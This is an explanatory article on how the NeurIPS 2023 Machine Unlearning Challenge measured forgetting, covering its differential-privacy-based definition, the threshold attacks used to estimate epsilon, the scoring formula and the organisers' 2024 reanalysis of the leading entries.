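# How the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge scored forgetting

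## Before the competition: why forgetting was defined as matching a retrained model

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. In autumn 2023 researchers from Google and several universities ran what they believed to be the first competition on the subject, the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge, named after the machine-learning conference that hosted it. Entrants wrote programs to make an age-guessing model forget the photographs of certain people. The organisers scored each program by how hard it was to tell its models apart from models that had never been trained on those photographs. This standard came from earlier research on what deleting someone's data should mean once a model has learned from it.

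### The deletion problem

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. But researchers had already trained thousands of models on the collection, and a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) carry traces of its training examples. As Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) point out in *Descent-to-Delete*, deleting a record from a database may keep it out of future models but doesn't remove its influence on existing ones.

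Regulators had started to notice this. In 2020, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned in draft guidance, quoted in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021), that erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete models and algorithms derived from the data of users who had left. In *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues thought the decision might prove to be a landmark. They also noted that training a modern model from scratch can take weeks and use resources worth millions, which makes retraining after every deletion request impractical.

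The forget set consists of the training examples to remove, and the retain set is all the rest. The original model is trained on both sets, while the retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning algorithm is meant to turn the original model into one as good as the retrained model, in far less time than retraining would take. Its output is called the unlearned model.

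### Why the organisers wanted one yardstick

By 2023, researchers had proposed many unlearning algorithms but had no agreed way to compare them. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023), in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, complained that some papers reported accuracy on the forget set, others the distance to a retrained model, and others the error rate of membership inference attacks, which guess whether an example was in a model's training data. They called this inconsistency "a serious impediment to progress in the field".

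Low accuracy on the forget set is also an unreliable sign of forgetting, because a model that never trained on a face can still guess its age group. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) reports that the competition's original model was right on 96.43 per cent of its test photographs, which were not in its training data. If a model suddenly got the forget set wrong, those errors could reveal whose photographs someone had tried to remove.

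Distance to a retrained model also fails as a measure of forgetting, because there is no single retrained model to measure from. Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues noted this in *Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides about the competition. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs with different random seeds end with different weights, even if neither trains on the forget set. A large gap between an unlearned model and one particular retrained model might therefore be due to chance.

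The solution is to compare the distribution of models that retraining produces over many seeds with the distribution that unlearning produces. The 2015 work that introduced the term "machine unlearning" used a deterministic definition that suited only very structured problems. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues proposed a definition under which a deletion succeeds if the updated model and the retrained model are equal in distribution. This is still the usual meaning of *exact* unlearning, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) uses essentially the same definition.

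Exact equality is hard to achieve with a neural network. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report on the competition, explains that the only known way is to retrain all or part of the model. Ginart and colleagues had already suggested requiring only that the two distributions be close, and they drew on differential privacy to measure closeness.

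### The definition

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a procedure that handles personal data, such as a training algorithm. A differentially private training algorithm has almost the same chance of producing any given sort of model whether or not the dataset includes a particular person's example, so the finished model reveals little about whether that person took part. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the chances with and without the example to e^ε, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. With both at zero, the chances are identical. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one chance can be up to 2.7 times the other, and an attacker who starts from even odds can correctly guess which dataset was used at most 73 per cent of the time.

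The organisers applied the same idea to unlearning. Write A for the training algorithm, D for the full training set, S for the forget set, D∖S for the retain set and U for the unlearning algorithm. Then U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every region R of the space of possible models, both of these hold:

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

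Here A(D∖S) is a retrained model and U(A(D), S, D) is an unlearned one. Any kind of model must be about as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining.

The definition may not need both inequalities. Suppose an unlearning algorithm can produce only half of the models that retraining can, each of them twice as often. The lower inequality holds with ε of about 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), because unlearning produces no model more than twice as often as retraining does. The upper inequality fails for any δ below one half, because retraining produces one of the missing models with probability 0.5 and unlearning never does. Gupta and colleagues deliberately kept only the lower inequality. They wanted to keep an observer from finding strong evidence that the company had skipped retraining, but did not mind strong evidence that it had retrained. The choice may matter little in practice, since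 every actual unlearning algorithm met both inequalities, as far as *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) could establish.

### Where it came from, and how it is weaker

The organisers credited their definition to 2021 conference papers by Sekhari et al., Gupta et al. and Neel et al. All three groups wanted a guarantee that would hold even in the worst case.

Neel and colleagues required closeness to retraining for all datasets and for every sequence of additions and deletions. Gupta and colleagues also let the requests depend on the models already published. For instance, a group of people might ask for their data to be deleted after security researchers show that a published model exposes them. SISA, a well-known method that splits the training data into parts and retrains only on the parts a deletion affects, had a perfect guarantee when requests did not depend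 on the published models. Gupta and colleagues constructed sequences of requests that did depend on them and broke this guarantee.

Sekhari and colleagues' definition covers every dataset and every forget set up to a given size. It compares the unlearned model with the result of training on the retain set *and then running the unlearning algorithm with nothing to delete*. The training algorithm therefore doesn't have to be random. However, an unlearning algorithm that always returned the same blank model would pass, so the definition must be combined with their separate requirement of low error on new data. The blank model would fail the competition's test, which compares the unlearned model with one simply retrained on the retain set.

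The competition's definition applies to one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set, rather than to the worst case over all of them. The organisers acknowledged that this made it weaker than earlier definitions. An algorithm could satisfy it for one collection of faces and fail on another, or fail on the same collection if different people asked for their data to be removed. It is stricter than Gupta and colleagues' definition in having two inequalities. Unlike a worst-case definition, it can be tested, because retraining and unlearning many times on one dataset takes a lot of computation but is possible, while no experiment can cover every possible dataset.

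### Why not train privately from the start?

An unlearning algorithm can satisfy the definition by returning the original model unchanged if the training algorithm is differentially private for groups. Removing any k examples then barely changes the distribution of trained models, so for any forget set of up to k examples, the original model is already close in distribution to a retrained one.

The standard method of private training, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each example on each update and adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate. The model loses this accuracy to protect everyone in the training data, even though only a few people have asked to be removed. Groups are harder to protect than single examples. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) sets out the standard result that a guarantee of ε for one example weakens to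 kε for k examples. An ε of 1 therefore becomes 100 for a hundred photographs, which is effectively no protection.

Sekhari and colleagues proved that this is wasteful for convex problems, a simple case in which any local minimum of the error is as low as any other. With n training examples and d model parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, private training allows at most about n/√d deletions before accuracy on new data suffers. An algorithm that looks at which examples it must remove can delete about n/d^(1/4), which is ten times as many when d = 10,000. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for the private approach.

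Deep neural networks are not convex, so these proofs do not carry over. According to the *Machine Unlearning* slides, the organisers considered asking entrants to prove a value of ε for their own algorithms, but someone would have had to check the proofs. They decided to estimate ε by experiment instead.

### From an attack to a value of ε

The tools came from work on membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker who can only query a model can often tell whether a given record was in its training data, because models tend to respond differently to examples they trained on. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94 per cent with Google's commercial service and 74 per cent with Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge data, it passed 70 per cent. If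 a model concerns a particular disease, knowing that a patient's record helped to train it may reveal that the patient has the disease.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) treated membership inference as a statistical test between two distributions of models, one trained with the target example and one without. Its attack, LiRA, trains many models of both kinds and reduces each to a single number based on its loss (a measure of error) on the target. It then fits a bell curve to each group and checks which curve better matches the number from the model under attack. Carlini and colleagues also warned against judging attacks by average accuracy. One simple attack was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time on the 1 per cent of examples it most confidently labelled as members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership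 Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reported that LiRA was still widely regarded as the best attack of its type when false positives must be very rare.

The June 2023 announcement named LiRA as an inspiration. In the unlearning version, the attacker tries to tell whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. The organisers define the false positive rate (FPR) as the share of unlearned models that the attacker labels as retrained, and the false negative rate (FNR) as the share of retrained models that the attacker labels as unlearned.

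Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on these two errors that holds for every possible test. Carried over to unlearning, the limit is:

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

Both limits follow from the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning. Let R be the set of models that the attacker labels as retrained. A retrained model falls in R with probability 1 − FNR, and an unlearned model with probability FPR. Substituting these into the upper inequality of the definition gives 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges into the second limit. The same argument applied to the models outside R gives the other limit. If ε and δ are both small, no attacker can keep both error rates low, however much computing power they have.

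An experimenter can run this backwards, by measuring the two error rates of an attack and working out the smallest ε that would allow them:

ε̂ = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

If an attack has an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, and δ is close to zero, the first term is log(0.8/0.3), about 0.98, and the second is log(0.7/0.2), about 1.25. ε̂ is the larger of the two, about 1.25. An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin has both rates at 0.5, which gives an ε̂ of zero. If both rates are 0.05, ε̂ is about 2.9.

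A successful attack reveals a difference between the two distributions, and the true ε must be at least as large as the attack's error rates imply. Those rates are estimated from a limited number of models, so a careful auditor allows for sampling error. Jagielski and colleagues calculated that even a perfect attack over 500 trials can show only that ε is at least about 4.5, with 99 per cent confidence.

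A failed attack establishes much less than a successful one, because a better attack might have worked. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example from private training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The theory allowed an ε of up to 8. An earlier audit had measured less than 1, but a stronger audit found a value close to 8. The earlier result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the training was much more private than its guarantee.

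The same caution applies to attacks that use only a model's outputs. Reducing a model with millions of weights to one number per photograph makes the test practical, but Kairouz and colleagues proved that such processing can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, and it may hide a difference completely. Unlearned models can have a low ε̂ on their outputs even when their weights clearly differ from those of retrained models.

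## The score used in autumn 2023, step by step

Estimating ε for one algorithm takes one attack and many models. A competition also needs a score that ranks every entry and accounts for how accurate the models remain and how long the program takes to run. The organisers ran the competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, from 11 September to 30 November 2023, and received 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams.

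### The task and its rules

The photographs came from CASIA-SURF, a collection of faces, each labelled with one of ten age groups. The organisers trained the original model, a common 18-layer image classifier called ResNet-18, for 30 passes over the training photographs. They put roughly 2 per cent of those photographs in the forget set. They kept all of a person's pictures in the same set, because otherwise even a retrained model would have learned from faces it was supposed never to have seen.

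Entrants submitted code and never had access to the faces or the models. The starting kit let them practise on CIFAR-10. The organisers published the general design of the score in August 2023 but kept secret how they turned a model's output into a single number and which attacks they ran on that number. In their 2024 report, Triantafillou and colleagues explain that they didn't want programs tailored to those details. They released the scoring code in May 2024, after the contest.

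The slides by Triantafillou and colleagues list two "nightmare scenarios" from before the launch. One was that nobody would beat the baseline, which trained the original model a little longer on the retain set. In the end, 40 per cent of the leaderboard beat it. The other was that someone would find a backdoor in the evaluation and win without unlearning.

During the contest, a public leaderboard showed scores for one split of the training data into forget and retain sets. For the final ranking, the organisers made a second split with a new random seed, so that tuning a program to the first forget set would help less.

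### From a photograph to two lists of numbers

Kaggle's machines ran each entry 512 times with different random seeds, always starting from the same original model. The organisers compared the 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. They needed only one set of retrained models for all the entries. *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition* (Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues), the released code, also saves these models for reuse.

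The next step was to run every model on every photograph in the forget set and record p, the probability the model gave to the correct age group. The scoring program converted p to log(p/(1−p)), the logit-scaled confidence. A p of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. A confident model's probabilities bunch up just below 1, and the conversion spreads them into something closer to a bell curve. LiRA relies on that shape. The conversion matters less here because the competition's attacks only compare the numbers with thresholds, and converting them leaves the models in the same order.

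Each photograph now has two lists of 512 numbers, one from the unlearned models and one from the retrained models. The organisers estimated a separate ε for each photograph rather than a single ε for all of them pooled together. In their scoring document for the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition, they explain that some examples are harder than others, so confidences fall in different ranges for different photographs and a pooled comparison would be unreliable.

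An algorithm that produces nearly the same model every time can score badly even if that model is good, because retraining produces models that vary from run to run. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, by Ahn, Lee and colleagues, describes this problem in their entry, which finished eighth. Their method resets some of the network's layers to random values and then trains on the retain set. An early version that chose the layers at random scored 0.0617. Choosing them by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly weights affect a model's predictions, lowered the score to 0.0486, slightly worse than the 0.0496 they got without resetting anything. The paper attributes the low score to resetting the same layers in all 512 runs.

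### Finding the strongest attack

The attacker's job is to look at one number and guess which list it came from. The organisers used two kinds of rule:

- With a single threshold t, the attacker guesses that any model above t belongs to whichever group has the higher median.
- With two thresholds, the attacker guesses that any model between them belongs to the group with the more sharply peaked distribution.

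The second kind, which uses two thresholds, helps when the two groups have the same centre but different spreads. Suppose both follow bell curves, and the retrained models' curve is three times as wide. A single threshold at the centre is useless, since half of each group lies on either side. Moving it outwards separates only one of the two tails where retrained models are more common. By a calculation not in the organisers' papers, the best single threshold would classify about 62 per cent of models correctly, and the best pair about 74 per cent. Distributions like this appeared in the competition, and the organisers found the two-threshold rules "really important". They worried that rules with three or more thresholds might pick up chance patterns in the particular models instead of real differences.

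The scoring program tried many attacks for each photograph, each using one threshold or a pair of thresholds. It calculated the FPR and FNR of each attack, converted them to ε̂ with the formula from differential privacy, and kept the largest ε̂, which came from the strongest attack. The organisers fixed δ at a small value that they do not give in their scoring document.

If both error rates were zero, the rule had separated the two lists perfectly, and the program set ε̂ to infinity. If exactly one was zero, the program discarded the rule, because the organisers suspected that this result came from having too few models.

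Discarding those rules may lose little. Suppose 200 retrained models have higher confidence than every unlearned model. A threshold just below those 200 has an FPR of zero, so the program discards it. But if the program also tries a slightly lower threshold with only one unlearned model above it, at least 200 retrained models are above it too, and ε̂ is at least log 200, or about 5.3 (with δ close to zero).

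### From ε̂ to the final score

The program then sorted the photographs by their ε̂ into 13 bins, each 0.5 wide. A photograph in bin n received 2/2ⁿ points, so each step to a worse bin halved the points.

| ε̂ for the photograph | Points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.125 |
| … | … |
| 6.0 to 6.5 | 0.0002 |

These values come from the 2023 scoring document. The formula printed in the 2024 report would double them all, giving the first bin 2 points. That looks like a mistake, because the same report numbers the bins from 1. Doubling every value wouldn't change any ranking. The 2023 document has no bin for an infinite ε̂, but even the worst finite bin scores almost nothing.

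Forgetting quality, F, is the average number of points over the forget set. The final score adjusts it for accuracy:

Final score = F × (retain accuracy of unlearned models / retain accuracy of retrained models) × (test accuracy of unlearned models / test accuracy of retrained models)

Each of the four accuracies is an average over the unlearned or retrained models. A photograph with an ε̂ of 1.25, for example, earns 0.25 points. If all the photographs average 0.5 points, and the unlearned models have 97 per cent of the retrained models' retain accuracy and 95 per cent of their test accuracy, the final score is 0.5 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.46.

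Speed counted only as a pass or a fail, so an algorithm gained nothing by running faster than the limits required. The organisers rejected any algorithm that took more than about 20 per cent of the time retraining took, according to both the scoring document and the 2024 report (their slides give 10 per cent). Entrants also had to complete all 512 runs within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per model.

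Real scores were much lower than the one in the example. Ahn and colleagues list 0.0464 for the fine-tuning baseline and about 0.102 for the best runs of their own algorithms. The fifth-placed team scored 0.0785 on the second division of the data. An F of 0.1 could mean either that nearly every photograph had an ε̂ between 1.5 and 2.5, or that a tenth of them had an ε̂ below 0.5 while attacks on the rest succeeded almost perfectly.

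### What 512 models can measure

The number of models limits how large a finite ε̂ can be. The smallest error rate above zero is one model in 512. If the attacker makes one error of each kind and δ is negligible, ε̂ is log 511, or about 6.24. If it makes errors of only one kind, the program discards the rule, and if it makes no errors, ε̂ is infinite. The organisers therefore ended their bins at 6.5.

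Using fewer models lowers the highest finite ε̂, so scores from runs with different numbers of models aren't comparable. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) adapted the released code to CIFAR-10, because licensing restrictions kept them from using CASIA-SURF, and ran it with 20 models of each kind. The highest finite ε̂ is then log 19, about 2.94. They measured an F of about 0.019 for the winning algorithm. If they kept the 2023 bins, any image with a finite ε̂ would earn at least 0.031 points, so more than a third of the images must have earned less than that. The most likely reason is that a rule perfectly separated 20 unlearned models from 20 retrained ones, which is far easier to do by luck than with 512 of each.

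Small samples can also make ε̂ too high. The attacker chooses a threshold using the same models on which the program then counts the errors, so it can exploit chance differences between the two groups. A perfect unlearning algorithm produces models with exactly the same distribution as retrained ones. Even so, the retrained group might happen to have a slightly higher median confidence in one photograph, and four of the five most confident models might be retrained. A threshold just below those five has an FPR of 1/512 and an FNR of 508/512. With δ close to zero, ε̂ is log 4, or 1.39, so the photograph earns 0.25 points instead of 1.

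This would happen often. Each of the top five models is about equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, so the chance that at most one is unlearned is 6 in 32, or about 19 per cent. The reverse can happen among the models with the lowest confidence. Counting both ends, about a third of the photographs would lose at least three quarters of their points even though the unlearning was perfect. This calculation is not the organisers', and it assumes that the program tries every possible threshold. The result also depends heavily on δ. With a δ of 0.01, the four-to-one tail would not count, because 1 per cent of 512 is about five models, more than the four in the tail.

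To check for this kind of overfitting, the organisers Triantafillou and colleagues (2024) chose thresholds using 1,024 models of each kind and measured the errors on a fresh 1,024 of each. They smoothed the fresh samples first so that no error rate was exactly zero. F went up, as expected, but not by much, and the algorithms stayed in the same order. The score therefore seems safer for ranking algorithms than for judging how far each one is from perfect.

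To save computation, the organisers calculated ε̂ from the raw error rates with no allowance for sampling error, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound on the true ε. They said they might apply stricter bounds to the top submissions.

### Averaging over the forget set

If ten photographs all have an ε̂ of 0.7, each scores half a point and F is 0.5. If five have an ε̂ of 0.2 and the other five have 6.1, F is still 0.5 to three decimal places, but the people in those ten photographs have very unequal protection. An attacker who starts from even odds can be right at most 55 per cent of the time when ε is 0.2, and at most 99.8 per cent of the time when it is 6.1.

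*Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024) objects to averages because someone who asks for deletion and has no strict guarantee will care mainly about the worst that could happen to them. Differential privacy also covers the worst case, since its guarantee has to hold for everybody.

The organisers had considered scoring each algorithm by its highest ε̂. They expected this to be too pessimistic and to make algorithms hard to tell apart, since many might be equally bad in the worst case. Their later results support this. When they added each photograph's ε̂ over twelve unlearning methods, some totals came close to 72, about the maximum possible, so nearly every method would have had the same worst score.

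That is a good reason not to rank entries by the maximum, but it also means that some people got almost no protection from any of the twelve methods, and F does not show this. The points system gives entrants little reason to help these people. Lowering one photograph's ε̂ from 6.1 to 3.1 adds about 0.015 points, while lowering another's from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 0.5, so an entrant with limited time gains more by working on photographs that already have a low ε̂.

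The full distribution of ε̂ is more informative. In the organisers' histograms, the method by Ahn and colleagues left very few photographs with an ε̂ above 4, unlike other leading methods. A company worried about its worst-protected users might prefer this method to one with a higher F. The organisers also considered quantiles, such as the value of ε̂ that 95 per cent of photographs stay below, but thought their points gave a finer comparison between algorithms.

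### Multiplying by accuracy

The final score is much more sensitive to ε̂ than to accuracy. Raising a photograph's ε̂ by 0.5 halves its points, while losing 5 per cent of test accuracy relative to retraining lowers the score by only 5 per cent. If an algorithm lowered every photograph's ε̂ by 0.5, F would double, and both accuracies could then fall to 71 per cent of the retrained models' level without reducing the score, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. Few companies would accept an age-guessing model that had lost that much accuracy.

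Multiplying has an advantage over adding because an algorithm can't make up for destroying the model with a high F, or win on accuracy alone by leaving the model untouched. The accuracy penalty also had some effect in practice. In the 2024 comparison, it took the most from the method with the highest F, which resets 99 per cent of the weights.

Accuracy is the share of photographs that a model gets right. One age group is far more common than the others and makes up almost all of the forget set. A program that ruined the model's predictions for a rare age group would therefore lower accuracy very little, even though the organisers had given rare groups extra weight when training the original model so that it would learn them.

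The organisers acknowledged that no single score could capture forgetting, accuracy and speed together, but said they had combined the three for practical reasons, because Kaggle was hosting the contest. Some other researchers use the "average gap", which averages the differences in accuracy between unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain and test sets. A percentage point on the test set counts as much as one on the forget set, but this method measures forgetting by accuracy alone, without comparing distributions.

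## June 2024: what the score costs and whether cheaper versions agree

In 2023 the organisers wanted to use more than 512 models of each kind, but scoring each submission would have taken too long. The competition's scoring document raised the possibility of re-running the top five submissions later with many more models. In June 2024, Triantafillou and colleagues published a larger analysis of seven of the top eight entries, leaving out the fifth-placed one because they couldn't reproduce it. They compared these entries with older algorithms and checked whether versions of the test that needed less computation agreed with one that needed more.

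### Four versions of the test

The score compares unlearned models with retrained ones, but an evaluator also needs original models, because every unlearning run starts from one. Training an original model is random, so a rigorous test needs many of them too.

Let N be the number of unlearned models, and of retrained models, that go into one estimate of forgetting quality, F. Let E be the number of times the evaluator repeats the estimate to see how much it varies. The 2024 analysis mostly used N = 1,024 and E = 20, and compared four versions:

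- "Full" trains new original and retrained models for every repeat.
- Bootstrapping trains one large pool of models, unlearns each original model once, and draws 1,024 of each kind from the pool for every repeat. The same model can come up more than once in a draw.
- "Reuse-N-N" trains 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models once. Each repeat runs the unlearning algorithm again on the same original models.
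- "Reuse-N-1" starts every unlearning run from a single original model. The competition used this version, with N = 512 and no repeats.

| Version | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Reuse-N-1, as in the competition | 1 | 512 | 512 |

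An evaluator can reuse the trained models for every algorithm but has to repeat the unlearning runs for each one. At the competition's limit of about 56 seconds per run, the Full version's unlearning runs would take one machine 320 hours per entry, or about 70 years for all 1,923 submissions. If 56 seconds was about 20 per cent of the retraining time, training one model took just under five minutes, and training all 40,960 would add about 133 days. These are rough calculations, not the organisers' figures, and many machines could share the work, but they show why the contest used the version that needed the least compute.

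### The trouble with a single original model

In Reuse-N-1, the unlearned models all come from the same original model, so they lack much of the variation that retrained models get from starting with different random weights. Unless the unlearning algorithm adds its own randomness, its models will be too similar to one another.

Suppose an algorithm is perfect, so that over many original models, its unlearned models' logit-scaled confidence on a photograph follows the same bell curve as that of retrained models. Suppose also that eight ninths of the variance comes from the original model and one ninth from the unlearning run. If every run starts from the same original model, the unlearned models' curve is only a third as wide as the retrained models' curve.

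Even if the two curves have the same centre, an attacker can exploit the difference in width. If the attacker set two thresholds so that one of the 512 unlearned models fell outside them, about 155 retrained models would also fall outside. With δ close to zero, ε̂ is then about log 155, or 5.0, and the photograph scores about 0.001 points instead of the 1 it should have scored.

Entrants could raise their scores by adding randomness, and some did so deliberately. Ahn and colleagues, of team Forget, wrote that the score required "an appropriate level of randomness". The seventh-placed entry added noise to nine randomly chosen layers, partly to make its models more diverse. According to the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues, the fifth-placed team used one algorithm for 246 of its 512 runs and another for the remaining 266. The definition of unlearning allows this, since a program may choose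 between two methods at random. The slides give no score for either method alone on the final split, so it's unclear how much the mixture helped.

Some randomness is legitimate, but the noise needed to make up for having only one original model would be excessive in normal use. If the perfect algorithm in the example added enough noise to match retraining when run from only one original model, its curve over many original models would be about 37 per cent too wide.

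Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied the same shortcut with other algorithms in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning Using Only a Single Training Seed*. They compared 11 unlearning runs from one original model with 11 runs that each started from a different original model. The difference was especially large for SSD and LFSSD. Both methods are deterministic, so each always gave the same accuracy when run from the same original model, but its accuracy varied widely across original models.

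Running such an algorithm more times from the same start cannot reveal this variation. If Z is the result of a test and S is the random seed that produced the original model, then:

var(Z) = var(E[Z | S]) + E[var(Z | S)]

The first term is the variation between original models, and the second is the average variation between unlearning runs that start from the same model. An evaluator with a single original model can't measure the first term, and for a deterministic algorithm the second term is zero. The evaluator can also overestimate the total variation if the algorithm's results vary unusually widely from that one model. Lanyon and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, not ε̂, and tried only one example of each approach per setting, so their results support the argument but don't show how large the error was in the competition.

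The organisers' comparison does show an effect on one entry. The program by Fanchuan, the winning team, got a lower F under Reuse-N-1 than under the other versions. It was the most deterministic of the methods compared, because it adds no explicit noise. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that its models could not cover the whole range of retrained models from one starting point, particularly an unlucky one. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*, a paper from the second-placed team, also point out that the competition used one original model, whereas the LiRA attack uses many.

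Fanchuan won despite this handicap. Other nearly deterministic programs may have done badly because of it, but the 2024 analysis leaves them out, since it covers only entries that did well under Reuse-N-1.

### Which results were stable

The three other versions gave similar values of F and ranked the algorithms in the same order. Reuse-N-N needs only a twentieth as many trained models as Full, and the organisers used it for some of their later experiments.

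Reuse-N-N gives a less reliable estimate of its own uncertainty. Its 20 repeats share the same trained models, so they measure how much F varies between unlearning runs but not how much it varies with randomness in training. The Full version's repeats are independent, so they measure both.

Bootstrapping came reasonably close to Full with a pool of 8,192, which saves 60 per cent of the training. Smaller pools did worse. A draw of 1,024 contains about 960 different models on average when the pool has 8,192, but only about 650 when the pool has 1,024. Drawing more samples from the largest pool did not improve the estimate.

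The order stayed the same in the check for overfitting and when the sample size changed. The organisers chose thresholds using 1,024 models of each kind, then measured the errors on varying numbers of fresh models. More models gave a slightly lower average F, but the differences were well within the confidence intervals.

### The leading entries against older algorithms

Most of the leading programs had an erase phase, which damaged what the model had learned, and then a repair phase, which restored its accuracy by training on the retain set. They differed mainly in how they erased:

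- Fanchuan pushed the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all age groups. It then alternated between making the model's outputs for forget and retain photographs less alike and training on the retain set.
- Kookmin, in second place, reset 30 per cent of the weights in the convolutional layers, choosing them by how they affected the error on the two sets.
- Seif, in third, added random noise to the convolutional weights.
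- Sebastian, in fourth, reset the 99 per cent of weights closest to zero.

Triantafillou and colleagues compared the seven entries with five published algorithms, using the Full version with ten repeats. Several entries beat the published algorithms on both F and the final score. Sebastian had both the highest F and the largest accuracy penalty.

The adjustment hid some differences between methods. Kookmin and Seif kept high accuracy on the retain set but lost more accuracy on the test set, while Forget did the reverse. SCRUB, a published algorithm that trains a copy of the original model to match its outputs on the retain set but not on the forget set, kept high accuracy on both the retain and test sets but had a low F.

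Some photographs were hard for all twelve methods, but the difficulty of many others depended on the method. The hardest photographs were largely different for Sebastian and Forget, the two methods with the highest F. A person whom one of them protects badly might therefore be better protected by the other.

The organisers acknowledged that the entries had a strong advantage in the comparison with older algorithms, because entrants had spent weeks improving their programs against this score, whereas the inventors of the published algorithms may have had other goals. To compensate, the organisers tuned the published algorithms to get the highest final score, usually trying three values for each of three settings. They scored every combination ten times using Reuse-N-N with N = 512. For an algorithm with 27 combinations, that comes to 138,240 unlearning runs, and the organisers accepted that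 such tuning would often be impractical.

This partly answers the objection, because it makes it unlikely that the older algorithms lost merely through badly chosen settings. But adjusting three settings is more limited than designing an algorithm around a score, which the entrants could do with feedback from a public leaderboard. Seif's repair phase, for instance, contained weights fixed in advance for ten classes and for the distribution of ages in CASIA-SURF. The organisers used a new random division of the photographs for the 2024 analysis, so the entries had not simply adapted to one forget set, but they could still have adapted to the dataset, the type of network and the score.

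### Could a simpler measure replace the score?

The alternative that takes the least compute is the accuracy gap, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. It was probably the most common measure of forgetting in the literature. Fine-tuning, the competition's baseline, did badly on both this measure and F. Its models got 93.6 per cent of the forget set right, compared with 85.6 per cent for retrained models, and its F was the lowest.

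In general, though, the accuracy gap was a poor guide to F. Several methods had similar gaps but very different values of F. Accuracy only measures whether the model's top prediction is correct, so a photograph counts the same whether the model gives the correct age group a probability of 0.6 or 0.999. Averaging over the forget set also hides errors that cancel out, so an algorithm can be too accurate on some people and not accurate enough on others and still have no gap. It can also match the average accuracy of retrained models while producing models that vary too little from run to run.

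The organisers also tried a simple membership inference attack, which uses a classifier to distinguish forget photographs from test photographs by an unlearned model's losses. Because the two sets might differ, even perfect unlearning might not bring the classifier's accuracy to 50 per cent. The organisers therefore used the attack's accuracy on retrained models as the target and measured the distance from it.

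Even with 500 unlearned and 500 retrained models, the confidence intervals were very wide. The leading entries seemed to do better than fine-tuning on this measure too, but they ranked in a different order, and Sebastian no longer stood out. The organisers could not say with any confidence how closely the attack's results tracked F. In their data, neither of the measures that needed less compute could replace F.

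### A second dataset

To see whether the algorithms worked on another dataset, the organisers tested them on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters from many writers. They made the new task as similar to the old one as they could by cutting the collection to the same size as CASIA-SURF, using the same type of network, and putting all of a writer's characters in either the forget set or the retain set. The forget set had 467 images and the retain set 23,853. The main differences were the images, the number of classes (62 instead of ten), and the length of training (120 passes over the data instead of 30).

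The organisers ran each algorithm with its CASIA-SURF settings and then again after light tuning. Some of the leading entries still beat the published algorithms, but others did not. Sebastian was by far the best without any tuning. After light tuning, Random Label, a published method that trains on the forget set with random labels before repairing the model, did better than some of the top entries. The organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan among those they tried. They ran Seif without its age-group weights because those weights made no sense for 62 classes.

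This tests how easily someone can reuse the methods. The organisers warned against treating it as a measure of how well they could do with extensive tuning. When reused, the competition's winner did badly even on a problem designed to resemble the original one.

### When testing costs more than retraining

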